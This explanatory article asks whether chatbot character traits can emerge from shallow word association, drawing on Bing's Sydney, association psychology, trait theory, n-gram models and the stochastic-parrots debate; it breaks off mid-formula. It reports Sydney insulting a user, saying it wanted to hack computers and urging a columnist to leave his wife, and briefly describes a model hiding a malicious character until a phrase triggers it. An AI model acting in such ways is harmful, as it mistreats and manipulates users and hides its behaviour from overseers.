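# Whether character traits can emerge from shallow association in language models

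## Word association, text prediction and the disputed question

A large language model is a computer program that learns from a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. Many chatbots built on such models behave as if they had a character. Some are steadily warm or flattering, and a few have turned hostile. Researchers disagree about whether this behavior comes only from learned links between words, or whether the model has formed an internal picture of a kind of person that shapes what it writes. An early case that drew wide attention is "Sydney", the character users met in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in February 2023.

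Sydney was Microsoft's codename for the chat mode of its Bing search engine. Microsoft gave the chatbot a long system prompt, which is text that an operator places before the user's input. *Sydney Telling Fables on AI and Humans* (Milička and Bednářová, 2026) reproduces the prompt's opening lines, which tell the model that it identifies as "Bing Search", not as an assistant, and that it does not disclose the name Sydney. Those lines do not call for a bad temper, but users soon encountered one. Ben Thompson, who writes the newsletter Stratechery, described an "at-times combative personality". When he referred to the chatbot as a girl and would not apologise, it told him that he was not a good person, said that it would block him and said goodbye. The *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose talked with it for two hours. According to Understanding AI's *The many masks LLMs wear*, it told him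 that it wanted to hack other computers and encouraged him to leave his wife.

Milička and Bednářová write that the character arose "rather by accident". They blame the strange prompt, along with training for conversation that was probably imperfect and a method of picking words that was probably badly chosen. This is an informed guess, because the versions of the model that ran Sydney are no longer available and outsiders cannot repeat the episode with one of the suspected causes removed. Microsoft changed the service within a few weeks, after which users could no longer call up the character.

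### How a language model produces text

A model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given "The cat sat on the", it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and "mat" will probably come out near the top. The program picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation for the next. The context window is the stretch of preceding text that the model can take into account. In a chat, it holds the system prompt, the earlier turns of the conversation and the latest question. Thompson noticed that the chatbot Sydney was much more likely to fall back into the plain Bing manner after it answered with a search result, and he suspected that the most recent answer had the most influence on the next one.

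Between the text and the probabilities lies a network of many layers. The network first turns each token into a list of numbers. Each layer then recalculates these lists, drawing on the lists for earlier tokens and on a large set of fixed numbers, the weights, that the model acquired in training. The numbers that pass through the layers while the model processes a particular text are its activations. At the end, the network gives every token *i* in the vocabulary a score *z*ᵢ, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

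p(i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

*T* is the temperature, which the operator sets. Suppose there are only three possible tokens, with scores of 2, 1 and 0. At a temperature of 1, their probabilities are about 67%, 24% and 9%. At a temperature of 2, they are closer together, at about 51%, 31% and 19%. At 0.5, the first token's probability rises to about 87%. Picking a token at random according to these probabilities is called sampling.

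The weights come from training, which has two main stages. In pretraining, the developer runs the model over vast amounts of text. At each position, an automatic procedure adjusts the weights slightly to make the token that actually came next more probable. The resulting base model has no consistent way of responding. If asked for the capital of France, it may continue with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy, because lists of similar questions are common in its training text. Developers found that a base model gives the answer if they write the prompt like a script, with a line for a user and a line for an assistant.

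Post-training makes that assistant role permanent. Understanding AI recounts that in its InstructGPT work of early 2022, OpenAI first trained a model on chat sessions that people had written. This is an example of fine-tuning, the further training of an already trained model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. OpenAI then had 40 contractors rank different responses and used the rankings for reinforcement learning, a method that makes highly rated kinds of output more likely. After these steps the model still scores possible next tokens, but the scores have changed.

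Later sections refer to two research tools, probes and steering. A probe is a simple classifier trained to read a property, such as the sentiment of a text, from a model's activations. A successful probe shows that the information is there, but the model may not use it. In steering, researchers add a chosen pattern to the activations, or remove it, and see whether the model's behaviour changes. Understanding AI describes a steering experiment in which researchers found a pattern that tracked how far a model was acting as an assistant. When a model had drifted out of that role, they brought it back by boosting the pattern.

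### Ranked associations

Psychologists were collecting ranked responses to words long before anyone built a language model. In work published in 1910, Kent and Rosanoff, in *A Study of Association in Insanity*, read a hundred words aloud to each of a thousand people and asked for the first word that came to mind. To the cue "table", these were some of the answers:

| Response to "table" | Share of people |
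|---|---|
| chair | 26.7% |
| wood | 7.6% |
| furniture | 7.5% |
| round | 1.0% |

Such a ranking of responses to a cue, from most to least strongly associated, is called an associative hierarchy. Its shape varies with the cue. The thousand people gave 72 different words in response to "needle" and 280 in response to "anger".

Mednick (1962) introduced the idea of an associative hierarchy with a characteristic slope in *The associative basis of the creative process* to explain why some people have more creative ideas than others. In a steep hierarchy, one or two stock responses are much stronger than the rest, so a person who hears "table" says "chair" and then has trouble going on. In a flat hierarchy, the strengths are closer together, so "leg" and "food" are also fairly likely responses. Mednick proposed that creative people have flatter hierarchies.

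Benedek and Neubauer (2013), in *Revisiting Mednick’s Model on Creativity-Related Differences in Associative Hierarchies*, directly tested the claim that more creative people have flatter associative hierarchies, and found no support for it. They gave 150 students a minute per cue to write down every association they could, and compared the most and least creative thirds of the group. On average over six cues, about 70% of the students gave the most common response and about 22% gave the tenth most common, and the decline was equally steep in both groups. The creative students gave more unusual answers, but mostly because they were faster, at about 16 responses a minute against 13, and so got past the obvious ones sooner. The result covers only common responses and everyday creativity. Still, it is a reason not to infer a person's qualities directly from the shape of a ranking, since people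 with the same hierarchy can behave quite differently.

Kent and Rosanoff had met a related difficulty with subjects who consistently tended to answer with opposites. In a group of 49 chosen for this habit, 61% answered "swift" with "slow", compared with 19% of all subjects, and 47% answered "joy" with "sorrow", compared with 13.5%. Kent and Rosanoff declined to call the tendency a trait, although it looked rather like one because it appeared across so many unrelated cues. They saw no evidence that it was permanent, and thought it might be a temporary direction that the subject's associations had taken that day.

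### The same form in a language model

Researchers measure the strength of an association by dividing the number of people who gave a response by the total number of responses to that cue. The result estimates the probability of a response given a cue. A language model's output is the probability of a token given the preceding text, so the two have the same mathematical form, and one can put the same cues to people and to models. Rodriguez, Candito and Huyghe (2026), in *Modeling the Human Lexicon under Temperature Variations*, did this with 490 cues and three fairly small models, asking each model a hundred times per cue to match the hundred people who had answered it. For "beach", at a temperature of 1, the first responses came out as follows:

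| Respondents | Answered "sand" | Different answers |
|---|---|---|
| People | 47% | 30 |
| Mistral (7 billion weights) | 49% | 17 |
| Llama (8 billion) | 31% | 4 |
| Qwen (32 billion) | 100% | 1 |

Across all the cues, Rodriguez and colleagues found that Qwen tended to respond like one typical person asked repeatedly, giving very ordinary answers with little variety. However, the first row pools single answers from a hundred different people, while each model's row contains a hundred answers from one system, so the ranking in the first row may not describe any one of those people.

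Sentence completion is closer than word association to a language model's basic task of predicting the next token. *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction* (2026) compares models' probabilities with human answers to 3,085 sentence openings, for each of which at least a hundred people had typed the next word. Human answers are whole words, which models may split into several tokens. The distinct answers average about 1.64 tokens each, so the comparison uses only the first token of each word.

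None of this explains how the ranking is produced. Benedek and Neubauer point out that the strength of human associations can be predicted well from how often words occur together in written text, and a program that only counted such pairs would also rank "sand" high for "beach". Understanding AI gives the harder example of a mystery novel cut off just before the detective names the murderer. The output is still a ranked list of next tokens, but to put the right name at the top, a system has to have worked out something about the plot.

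### Counting words

The plainest way to compute such a ranking is an n-gram model, a text predictor that looks only at the last n−1 words and uses counts of what followed them in its corpus. Suppose that the whole corpus is three lines long:

1. the nurse is kind
2. the nurse is kind
3. the guard is rude

With n = 2, the model predicts each word from the one before it. "Kind" follows "is" twice in the corpus and "rude" follows it once, so after "is" the model gives "kind" a probability of two thirds, whoever the sentence is about. With n = 3, it uses the previous two words, and after "guard is" it gives "rude" a probability of 1. This apparent knowledge of the guard depends on the exact wording. If a sentence starts "the guard today is", the last two words are "today is", a pair that never occurs in the corpus. A common remedy is to fall back on the shorter context, "is", which gives "kind"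 a probability of two thirds.

The links in this model are shallow in the sense that they depend only on nearby text or surface wording, not on an inferred cause of the text, such as what sort of person the guard is. A modern language model takes in far more text at once than an n-gram model does, and it uses learned weights instead of a table of counts. Much of the dispute is about whether its links are also shallow in this sense.

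The distinction between shallow and deep associations is easy to confuse with Mednick's distinction between steep and flat ones. Steepness describes how unequal the probabilities are, and depth describes what they depend on. After "once upon a", an n-gram model puts nearly all the probability on "time", so the ranking is steep even though the link is shallow. After "the", it spreads the probability over thousands of words, so the ranking is flat and the link is just as shallow. A ranking that rests on an inferred cause can also be flat or steep. A reader who has followed every clue in a mystery may be torn between four suspects in the middle of the book and certain of one at the end. Raising the temperature likewise flattens a model's ranking without changing its weights. Qiu and Hu (2025) use "deep" in another sense in *Deep Associations, High Creativity*, which tests models by having them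 produce chains of associated words. Their deep associations are links between words that are far apart in meaning, whatever process produced them.

### The competing answers

Sydney's conversations spread through newspapers, blogs and social networks, and from there into the training text of later models. Milička and Bednářová gave twelve models, some newer than Sydney and some as old, the system prompt "You are Sydney" and asked for fables. The original Sydney often repeated nearly identical phrases, which they think a faulty sampling method probably caused. They found the same habit in fables from large recent models that have no such fault. They offer this as an example and did not count how often it happens, but it suggests that a name can prompt a model to write in a particular style. The two sides disagree about whether the name is simply linked to that style of phrase or evokes a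 character who writes that way.

One view is that shallow association cannot produce a character. On this view, a system that only ranks continuations by their learned links to the preceding text has no lasting tendencies of its own, and what users take for a temperament reflects the prompt and the training text.

The opposing answer is that large models learn to represent the people who wrote the text, because knowing what someone is like makes it easier to predict what they will write next. On this view, the model forms these representations in pretraining, post-training narrows them towards an assistant, and they then govern how the model itself behaves.

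A third answer is that many weak, shallow associations may favor similar behavior and together produce a tendency that holds across situations, without a hidden cause of either kind.

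## What counts as a character trait, and what makes one emergent

People who disagree about whether Sydney had a character may disagree about how the program worked, or only about what the word "character" means. Psychologists and philosophers also disagree about what a trait is in human beings. Some treat it as a summary of how often a person behaves in a certain way, while others treat it as something inside the person that causes the behavior.

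### Summaries and causes

Buss and Craik (1983), in *The Act Frequency Approach to Personality*, defend the summary view. On their reading, "Mary is arrogant" means that Mary performed many arrogant acts compared with the norm over some period of observation. To find out which of two people is more dominant, an observer can follow both for a week and count each person's dominant acts.

To decide which acts belong to which trait, they asked students to think of the most dominant people they knew and write down things those people had done. They did the same for five other traits and listed 100 acts for each. Panels of judges then rated how good an example of the trait each act was. Forbidding someone to leave the room was among the central examples of dominance, and walking ahead of everybody else was among the marginal ones, so very different acts can count towards the same trait. Judges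 often disagreed in their ratings, and more so for some traits than others. Their average agreement was 0.44 for quarrelsome acts and only 0.12 for agreeable ones, where 1 would be perfect. People who score a chatbot for warmth are likely to disagree in a similar way.

A summary of behaviour doesn't explain it, and Buss and Craik accept this. They compare a person with a pane of glass. The glass shows its brittleness by shattering, and its molecular structure explains why it shatters. A person shows dominance by taking charge after an accident, but the explanation has to come from something other than the trait, such as genes or social roles. The tally of past acts can still be used to predict behaviour, much as an insurer uses past claims to predict future ones. Vollmer (1993), in *A theory of traits*, criticised the approach for leaving behaviour unexplained. Some philosophers make dispositions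 explanatory by identifying them with their causes, so that brittleness is a kind of bonding between molecules.

If traits are causes, we still need to say what sort of cause they are. *Against Reductivist Character Realism* discusses an aggressive person called Krista. Reductivists like the philosopher Christian Miller think her aggression consists of many smaller dispositions, such as a readiness to believe that force gets people to do what you want. The paper argues instead that Krista has these smaller dispositions because she is aggressive. A chatbot's hostility might likewise be the sum of many small learned tendencies, or it might be the effect of a hidden variable, an unobserved cause that makes many observed behaviours vary together.

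People can also see a trait where there is no matching cause. *The Situated Assessment Method (SAM2)* gives the example of "brisk" weather. The word describes how the air feels to someone who steps outside, and a meteorologist would not look for a disposition of briskness in the atmosphere.

### Behaviour that varies with the situation

In 1968, the psychologist Walter Mischel challenged both accounts in *Personality and Assessment*. In its best-known passage, quoted in *Persons, behaviors and situations* (Funder, 2009), Mischel observed that scores on a personality questionnaire usually correlate at only 0.20 to 0.30 with anything measured by other means, where 0 is no relation and 1 is a perfect one. He called this the "personality coefficient". A person's behaviour in one situation is also a poor guide to their behaviour in another.

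One reply is to average. If behaviour in any two situations correlates at *r*, then a formula from the early twentieth century gives the correlation between the average over *k* situations and the average over another *k*:

R = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

If behavior in one situation correlates with behavior in another at *r* = 0.2, averages over 20 situations correlate at about 0.83. People can therefore differ reliably in how friendly they are overall even though one friendly act predicts little about the next. Funder considers the debate long over. He points out that correlations of the size Mischel criticized match the effects in some famous demonstrations of the power of situations, and allow correct either-or predictions 65–70% of the time.

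Mischel and Shoda (1995), in *A Cognitive-Affective System Theory of Personality*, reply that averaging discards what is most distinctive about a person. Their evidence comes from a six-week summer camp, where observers watched children aged 7 to 13 for an average of 167 hours each and recorded their behavior in five situations: when another child teased them or approached them in a friendly way, and when an adult praised, warned or punished them. Child 9 was far more verbally aggressive than the others after a warning from an adult, but less aggressive than average when another child was friendly. Child 28's aggression was highest, relative to the other children's, when another child was friendly.

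The average correlation between a child's profile on one set of occasions and their profile on another was 0.47 for verbal aggression and 0.41 for compliance, but only 0.19 for friendly and helpful talk. If these patterns were noise, the average correlation would be zero. Mischel and Shoda conclude that personality appears in stable "if … then" profiles as well as in average behavior.

Funder objects that such profiles are much less stable than average levels. One later analysis put their stability at about 0.30, compared with 0.80 for average levels. Funder also objects that the profiles can be so narrow that they become circular. Saying that someone dominates business meetings because of a tendency to dominate business meetings explains little.

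The circle is even easier to fall into with a chatbot, because the "if" may be only a string of words. Mischel and Shoda deliberately defined their situations by psychological features, such as criticism, rather than by places or activities, so that a profile could carry over to new settings. "Hostile if someone criticises it, in whatever words" is such a profile. "Hostile if the prompt contains the word *Sydney*" may only record which words set off which replies. A definition for language models therefore needs to specify that the situations differ in wording, which psychologists seldom had to spell out. A character trait is a lasting tendency that shows in related behaviour across situations with little wording in common.

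### Two definitions made for language models

Ward, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits*, define traits by behaviour alone, so that people can describe a model in everyday terms without assuming it has a human mind. A measure *m* takes a list of prompts and responses and returns a score, such as the percentage of questions the model answered truthfully. A trait is a particular score *s*. The smaller the average of (*m* − *s*)² over repeated samples, the more consistently the model exhibits the trait. A character is a list of such scores.

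Ward and colleagues introduce consistency partly to rule out a program that answers at random and happens to score well on one sample. Random answering can still meet the definition, though. A program that flips a coin on each of ten thousand yes-or-no questions will score very close to 50% every time, so it consistently has the trait of being 50% truthful.

Ward and colleagues also ask whether a trait persists through a conversation. They call a trait stationary if its scores have the same probability distribution in each successive stretch of the conversation, and reflective if the model's expected score matches the behaviour already in the context. They filled the start of a conversation with ready-made multiple-choice answers, some harmful and some harmless, and then let the model continue. GPT-4's harmfulness was roughly stationary, while the weaker davinci model drifted towards the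 behaviour already in the context. On truthfulness, however, GPT-4 started giving false answers after a long run of them. Ward and colleagues suspect that, of the models they tested, only GPT-4 was capable enough to pick up the pattern.

Their framework includes a short theorem showing that every trait is stationary if neither the new prompts nor the model's responses depend on the earlier conversation. A temperament that stays steady through a long conversation is therefore some evidence of character, but only if the system can read the whole conversation, because otherwise the earlier turns could not have changed its temperament.

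In *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026) use "character" for a lasting internal disposition that a model acquires in training, and "persona" for its outward expression, which a prompt can switch on or off. A model could then have a malicious character and behave well until some phrase activates it. "Persona" usually has a wider sense, covering any character that a language model can enact in text, including the default assistant. Su and colleagues propose that character is a hidden variable that controls responses across many tasks, which would explain why fine-tuning on narrow material can change behaviour broadly.

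Their use of the word "character" shifts slightly, from stable tendencies in behaviour across contexts to the variable that governs behaviour. The second is a cause of behaviour rather than a summary of it, so it takes more evidence to establish.

### Three senses of "emergent"

A trait can be emergent in the sense that nobody designed it. Sydney's combative manner qualifies if it arose by accident, as Milička and Bednářová believe. The word can also describe a property that only the whole system has. For example, each bird in a flock keeps close to its neighbours, matches their direction and avoids bumping into them, and the flock as a whole steers around obstacles.

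In writing about language models, "emergent" has often had another meaning, describing an ability that appears suddenly as models grow. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) traces this use to a 2022 paper by Jason Wei and colleagues, which called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. In a standard example, three-digit addition, a model with 6 billion weights got 1% of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%.

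Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that some of these jumps disappear under a more gradual measure of success. For example, suppose that an answer has four digits, that a model gets each digit right independently, and that only fully correct answers count. If the accuracy per digit rises from 32% to 53% to 95%, the share of correct answers rises from about 1% to 8% to 81%, which looks like a sudden jump. Krakauer and colleagues note that other researchers have questioned how generally this reply holds. The dispute matters little for character, since a trait that nobody designed could just as well develop gradually.

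Krakauer and colleagues do not require emergence to be sudden. They argue that, in the study of complex systems, a claim of emergence requires at least a new, shorter description of the whole that still predicts its behaviour. For example, engineers can predict how water flows from quantities such as mass and pressure, without following each molecule. For a language model, the equivalent would be a small number of internal variables that predict its behaviour without reference to individual weights. Good performance cannot show that such variables exist, so researchers have to look inside the network.

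They are also wary of calling something emergent merely because it is surprising. In a crystal, simple and nearly identical parts produce a structure that nobody put in, which they call "knowledge-out" emergence. A language model is a "knowledge-in" system because it takes its structure from human writing, and a surprising ability may have come more or less directly from that writing. Few people who make claims about chatbot personalities try to meet this demanding standard. Most call a trait emergent if nobody wrote it or trained for it directly and it appears in the behaviour of the whole system.

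### Three test cases

An n-gram model trained only on angry letters produces angry text whatever the prompt. By Buss and Craik's tally it is extremely hostile. Its score is consistent in Ward and colleagues' sense, and the trait is also stationary, provided that each new question is longer than the model's context of a few words. The model is hostile even across prompts with little wording in common, but only because its corpus is so one-sided. If the corpus also contained an equal number of friendly letters, the tone of the output would depend on the last few words of the prompt.

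Whether this hostility has an inner cause depends on what counts as an inner cause. If brittleness can be a pattern of molecular bonds, then perhaps hostility can be a table of word counts, and the table would be the cause. But if the cause has to be a single variable that produces the many angry phrases, the model has no such cause. In either case the trait is hardly emergent, because someone put the anger into the model by choosing angry letters to train it on.

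The next case is an actor playing a miser. The actor counts as miserly if we tally only the performance, but probably not if we tally the whole week. The actor also has a stable profile, "stingy if on stage", of the kind that Funder finds uninformative. Su and colleagues' terms fit awkwardly, because the outward persona does not express a matching inner character. But the actor's inner understanding of what misers are like still governs the performance. If another actor departs from the script and asks for a loan, the miser will find a way to refuse. Someone who is not a miser can therefore have an inner cause of miserly behaviour. An actor who never left the stage would be harder to classify, and a chatbot that post-training keeps in one role is in roughly that position.

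The last case is an assistant that is polite only because it begins every reply with "Thank you for your kind question". It scores high on a simple count of polite acts. But Buss and Craik expect a trait to cover acts that look different from one another, and they list "dispositional versatility" among the things to measure besides the count. Under Ward and colleagues' definition, the result depends on the measure used. The assistant scores 100% every time if the measure checks for a polite phrase, but could get any score if it rates the rest of the reply.

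| What a trait requires | Model of angry letters | Actor playing a miser | Assistant with a stock phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many acts of the kind (Buss and Craik) | Yes | Only if the tally covers the stage alone | Yes on a bare count, weakly if variety matters |
| A consistent score (Ward and colleagues) | Yes | On stage | Yes, if the measure counts the phrase |
| A lasting tendency across different wording | Yes, because of its one-sided corpus | No, it ends with the play | No |
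| An inner disposition that controls behaviour (Su and colleagues) | Only if a table of counts qualifies | No, although an understanding of misers controls the performance | No |

Much of the disagreement in the table is about how to use words. Two people could agree on what is in the n-gram model's corpus and on every sentence it will produce, and still disagree about whether to call it hostile. But a disagreement about what would happen if someone changed the system would be about facts. For example, the assistant stops being polite without its stock phrase, while the actor stays miserly in an unscripted scene. Likewise, no definition settles whether a large language model's hostility would carry over to requests worded quite differently from anything that set it off before, or whether altering one internal state would change many kinds of hostile behaviour together.

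## The argument that shallow association cannot produce character

Someone who doubts that Sydney's hostility could carry over to differently worded requests can argue as follows:

1. A character trait links behaviours that share no wording. A hostile person insults strangers, but may also withhold a phone message or hope that a colleague's talk goes badly.
2. Shallow association links only things that occur together or look alike.
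3. So shallow association cannot produce a character trait.
4. Language models are shallow associators.
5. So language models have no character traits.

The argument has no single author, and its parts come from linguistics, philosophy and the criticism of chatbots. Steps 1 to 3 are about concepts, so readers can assess them without examining a language model. Step 4 is an empirical claim about particular models, and it could be true of a small model but false of a large one. A person can therefore accept the first three steps and still believe that today's chatbots have characters.

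### Three meanings of "shallow"

"Shallow" can mean that a predictor has a short window, that it responds only to surface wording, or that it computes its answer in few steps. Critics of language models often shift between these meanings.

Having a short window, as an n-gram model does, is different from relying on surface wording. A system that relies on surface wording responds to which words and marks occur, but not to what they describe or who wrote them. A program that gives rude replies whenever the word "Sydney" appears anywhere in a conversation has a very long window, but it still relies on surface wording. A person who reads only "She slammed the door" sees just four words and still infers that someone is angry.

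The number of steps is the length of the chain of operations from the text to the prediction, where each operation uses the result of the one before. Looking up a pair of words in a table takes one step. A cipher in which each letter's code depends on the previous letter's code can take thousands of steps, all of them on surface wording. The number of layers in a language model limits how many steps it can take before each token, although writing out its working gives it more.

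The short window is the easiest of these to define exactly. In *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems*, Riis (2026) treats a body of text as a probability distribution over sequences of tokens, and calls it n-shallow if the next token depends only on the preceding n−1 tokens. The distribution is n-deep if it is not (n−1)-shallow, which means that any window shorter than n tokens misses some of what the next token depends on. To check whether a text is n-shallow, one uses the frequencies of its n-token strings to predict the frequencies of longer strings, then compares the predictions with the actual frequencies.

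Riis's example has two tokens, 0 and 1, in the repeating text 001001001… The last two tokens always determine the next one, since 1 follows 00, and 0 follows both 01 and 10. The text is therefore 3-shallow, counting two tokens of context and the one predicted. One token of context is not enough, because 0 and 1 follow a 0 equally often. A model with n = 2 will therefore sometimes generate 0000, which never occurs in the text. It starts with 00 a third of the time and then adds two more zeros with a probability of 1/2 each, so the string has a probability of 1/3 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/12. (Riis prints 1/18, which does not fit the paper's own rule.) In total, the model gives 7/12 of its probability to four-token strings that never occur in the text. The text is therefore not 2-shallow, which makes it 3-deep as well as 3-shallow.

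Riis also measures the mismatch by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average number of extra bits needed to encode the real text using the model's probabilities. The divergence is zero if the text is n-shallow. For the model with n = 2, it is 4/3 bits per four-token string.

Depth in this sense does not depend on meaning. The text 001001001… expresses no temperament, and a meaningless pattern with a longer period would be even deeper. Riis does not claim that transformers, the type of network behind current language models, behave like n-gram models. The definition is useful here because it separates the effect of a longer window from everything else that people call depth.

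### From grammar to chatbots

The oldest part of the argument is about grammar. Chomsky's *Three Models for the Description of Language* (1956) showed that no finite-state Markov process, which produces a symbol each time it moves between a fixed number of states, can serve as a grammar of English. An n-gram model is one such process, with the last n−1 words as its state, and Chomsky found that raising n brings these models no closer to the output of an English grammar. English speakers can nest one "if... then" pair inside another, and no rule of grammar limits how many pairs may be open at once, so a fixed number of states is not enough to keep track of them all.

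This result does not carry over to character. A machine that cannot produce the unlimited nesting of English grammar may still keep a steady temper, which doesn't require such nesting. For example, a process with only two states, warm and curt, can stay in the warm state indefinitely and produce friendly sentences throughout.

In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988) criticised connectionism, a movement that modelled the mind as a network of simple units joined by weighted connections, much like the networks behind today's language models. They pointed out that the ability to think one thought comes with the ability to think related ones. For example, anyone who can think that the nurse thanked the guard can also think that the guard thanked the nurse. They explained this by supposing that the mind builds thoughts from reusable parts, as a language builds sentences,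 and argued that connectionist models lack such parts.

*Connectionism and the language of thought* (1994) summarizes the case against connectionism as a dilemma, which it goes on to dispute. According to the dilemma, a network that merely associates unstructured representations cannot explain much of cognition, while one that processes complex representations only shows how some hardware implements a mind that we already understood in other terms. In *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, Chater and Oaksford (1990) replied to this case that researchers had repeatedly tried to build structured representations into networks, so connectionism could not be defined by the absence of such representations.

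The second half of the dilemma does not rule out character in a network. If a network implements a structured representation of a hostile person, and that representation controls what the network writes, then the network has what is missing according to the first three steps of the argument, even if psychologists learn nothing new from it. Fodor and Pylyshyn also grant that, given enough units, networks can produce virtually any pattern of outputs from any pattern of inputs. A network's design therefore cannot establish step 4, which depends on what the particular network has learned.

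In the blog post *Better Babblers*, the economist Robin Hanson describes knowing how to write partly in terms of correlations between words. This includes knowing which word to start with, which word goes best with one given word, which goes best with two, and so on to higher orders. Counting is enough to learn the lowest orders, and machine learning reaches somewhat higher ones. Hanson thinks experts also have "deep" knowledge, which produces very high-order correlations and does not reduce well to low-order ones. He calls talk that relies mostly on low-order correlations "babbling".

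His evidence comes from 18 years of marking student essays. He writes that the median student learns which words tend to go together and which combinations sound good. Most students get an exam question wrong when the correct answer differs from the one these correlations suggest. The observation is informal and he gives no figures, but it suggests a good test, which is to ask about cases where the surface and the underlying structure point to different answers.

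Hanson also thinks that simple correlations are enough for most polite conversation, such as asking after someone's ill mother. If so, a babbler could easily seem warm, because polite conversation is where people usually notice warmth. The babbler would be less convincing when kindness calls for something unusual, such as refusing a loan to a friend who gambles.

Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) gave the argument its best-known form in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. They describe a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" according to how those forms combine in its training data, with no reference to meaning. The training data consists only of form and never included sharing thoughts with a listener, so in their view the output cannot rest on an intention to communicate, a model of the world or a model of the reader's state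 of mind. Their argument does not depend on the model using a short window of text, and they grant that transformers can seem coherent over several paragraphs.

They also explain why people still find a character in the output. When we read a stranger's writing, we form a partial picture of who wrote it and what they take for granted, and we use that picture to interpret the words. We do the same with a chatbot's text, although they think the picture describes nobody. This plausibly explains how a reader could find Sydney hostile whether or not it was. But people read each other's letters in the same way, and those letters do have authors, so we cannot tell from this habit whether a character is there.

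Bender and colleagues support their claim that models do not understand language by citing experiments on systems from 2021 or earlier. Researchers removed misleading clues from test questions and so exposed systems that had relied on them. *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the critique is refuted on some interpretations and still valid on others, because nobody defined it clearly. A commenter on the post recalls an earlier paper's claim that no pure language model could complete "Three plus five equals". The commenter also quotes one of the 2021 paper's authors, who wrote that "parroting" is central to how these models learn, since training rewards them for predicting the next piece of text. This describes the training fairly, but it doesn't explain what a network has to learn in order to predict well.

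Chetan Jaiswal, a computer science professor at Quinnipiac University, gave a version of this argument in Live Science's *AI can develop 'personality' spontaneously with minimal prompting, research shows*. The article reports a Japanese study in which identical chatbots came to behave differently as they talked to one another and stored the exchanges in memory. Jaiswal called the result "a patterned profile created using training data" rather than a human-like personality. He added that such a profile is easy to induce and modify through exposure to a style, rewards or the prompt.

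Language models change character more easily than people, who seldom do so within a sentence. But this is equally consistent with a model that selects among characters it represents and one that links prompts to styles of phrasing, and the training data could have produced either.

### One word in two roles

These critics mean different things by "shallow", and the argument works only if the word means the same in step 2 as in step 4. If it means a short window, steps 2 and 3 are fairly strong, because a predictor that uses only the last few words has no access to how the author behaved a page ago. But step 4 is then false of current language models, as Bender and colleagues in effect concede.

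Suppose instead that it means surface wording. Step 4 is then a serious claim, which researchers dispute with evidence from larger models. But step 3 becomes weaker, because behaviours can differ completely in wording and still "occur together", as step 2 requires. Someone who opens a letter with warm thanks may, nine pages later, describe lending a neighbour the car. "Thank you" and "he could keep it until Monday" share no wording, but a predictor with a long context window could learn to link them.

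If "shallow" means few steps of computation, then step 2 is unsupported. Counting the friendly sentences in a document takes very little computation, and a reader may learn a good deal about its author from the count.

### Two authors

A small invented corpus lets us calculate the effect of the window exactly. Half the documents come from a warm author, whose sentences are each friendly with probability 0.8, and half from a curt author, for whom the probability is 0.2. Given the author, the sentences are independent, and no document names its author.

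Half the sentences in the corpus are friendly. Each author's rate is 0.3 above or below that average, so the covariance between two sentences of the same document is 0.3² = 0.09. The variance of a single sentence is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so the correlation is 0.09 / 0.25 = 0.36. The correlation is the same for neighbouring sentences and for sentences a hundred lines apart, because the same person wrote them all.

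Now take a model that uses only the last sentence. If that sentence is friendly, the author is warm with probability 0.8, and the next sentence is friendly with probability

0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68.

After an unfriendly sentence, the probability that the next one is friendly is 0.32. The model can get these figures by counting how often a friendly sentence follows each kind, without knowing about authors.

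When the model writes its own text, each new sentence depends only on the one before, and the correlation between sentences *d* apart is 0.36 to the power *d*. A model that uses the last two sentences does somewhat better, giving a friendly sentence a probability of 0.76 after two friendly ones, 0.5 after one of each and 0.24 after two unfriendly ones.

| Distance between sentences | Corpus | Text by a model that uses one sentence | Text by a model that uses two |
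|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.13 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 0.36 | 0.05 | 0.19 |
| 5 | 0.36 | 0.006 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 0.36 | 0.00004 | 0.01 |

The one-sentence model's output would read as if its writer were friendly for a few lines and then turned curt for no reason. A longer window makes these shifts in tone rarer, but with any fixed window the correlation eventually fades to zero. In Riis's terms, the corpus is not n-shallow for any n if we treat whole sentences as tokens.

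An ideal predictor uses the whole document so far. A friendly sentence is four times as likely to come from the warm author as from the curt one, so after three friendly sentences the odds on the warm author are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 to 1. The fourth is then friendly with probability

(64/65) × 0.8 + (1/65) × 0.2 ≈ 0.79.

The one-sentence model still gives 0.68.

The example bears on the claim that a model trained only on form can learn only form. The corpus contains no information about authors except the tone of their sentences, yet the best way to predict the next tone is, in effect, to judge who is writing. So the fact that a model was trained only on text does not show that it has no picture of the writer. But the example also does not show that real training finds the best predictor. A network might learn a cruder one that predicts nearly as well.

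Even the ideal predictor has no lasting character of its own. If it starts from a blank page, its first sentence is friendly half the time. It then predicts each new sentence using the earlier ones as evidence about the author, so about half its documents are warm and half are curt. Its temperament is as steady as a person's within a document but does not carry over to the next, and it would need further training or a prompt to favour either the warm author or the curt one.

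What a model can learn about authors also depends on who wrote its corpus. If the one-sentence model's output replaced the original documents, the new corpus would no longer have two distinct authors, and even an ideal predictor trained on it would gain nothing from looking back more than one sentence. Riis proves a similar general result for n-gram models that repeatedly learn from a corpus and publish what they generate. The corpora that remain stable are n-shallow, even if the models look several tokens ahead as they write. Longer-range structure can survive if publishers select texts by a standard that requires it.

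### Steadiness and transfer

It is tempting to conclude that a model with a steady temper must have inferred a character. But the ideal predictor's judgement depends on the document only through one number, *k*, which is the number of friendly sentences minus the number of unfriendly ones. The odds on the warm author are 4 to the power *k*, and the probability that the next sentence is friendly is

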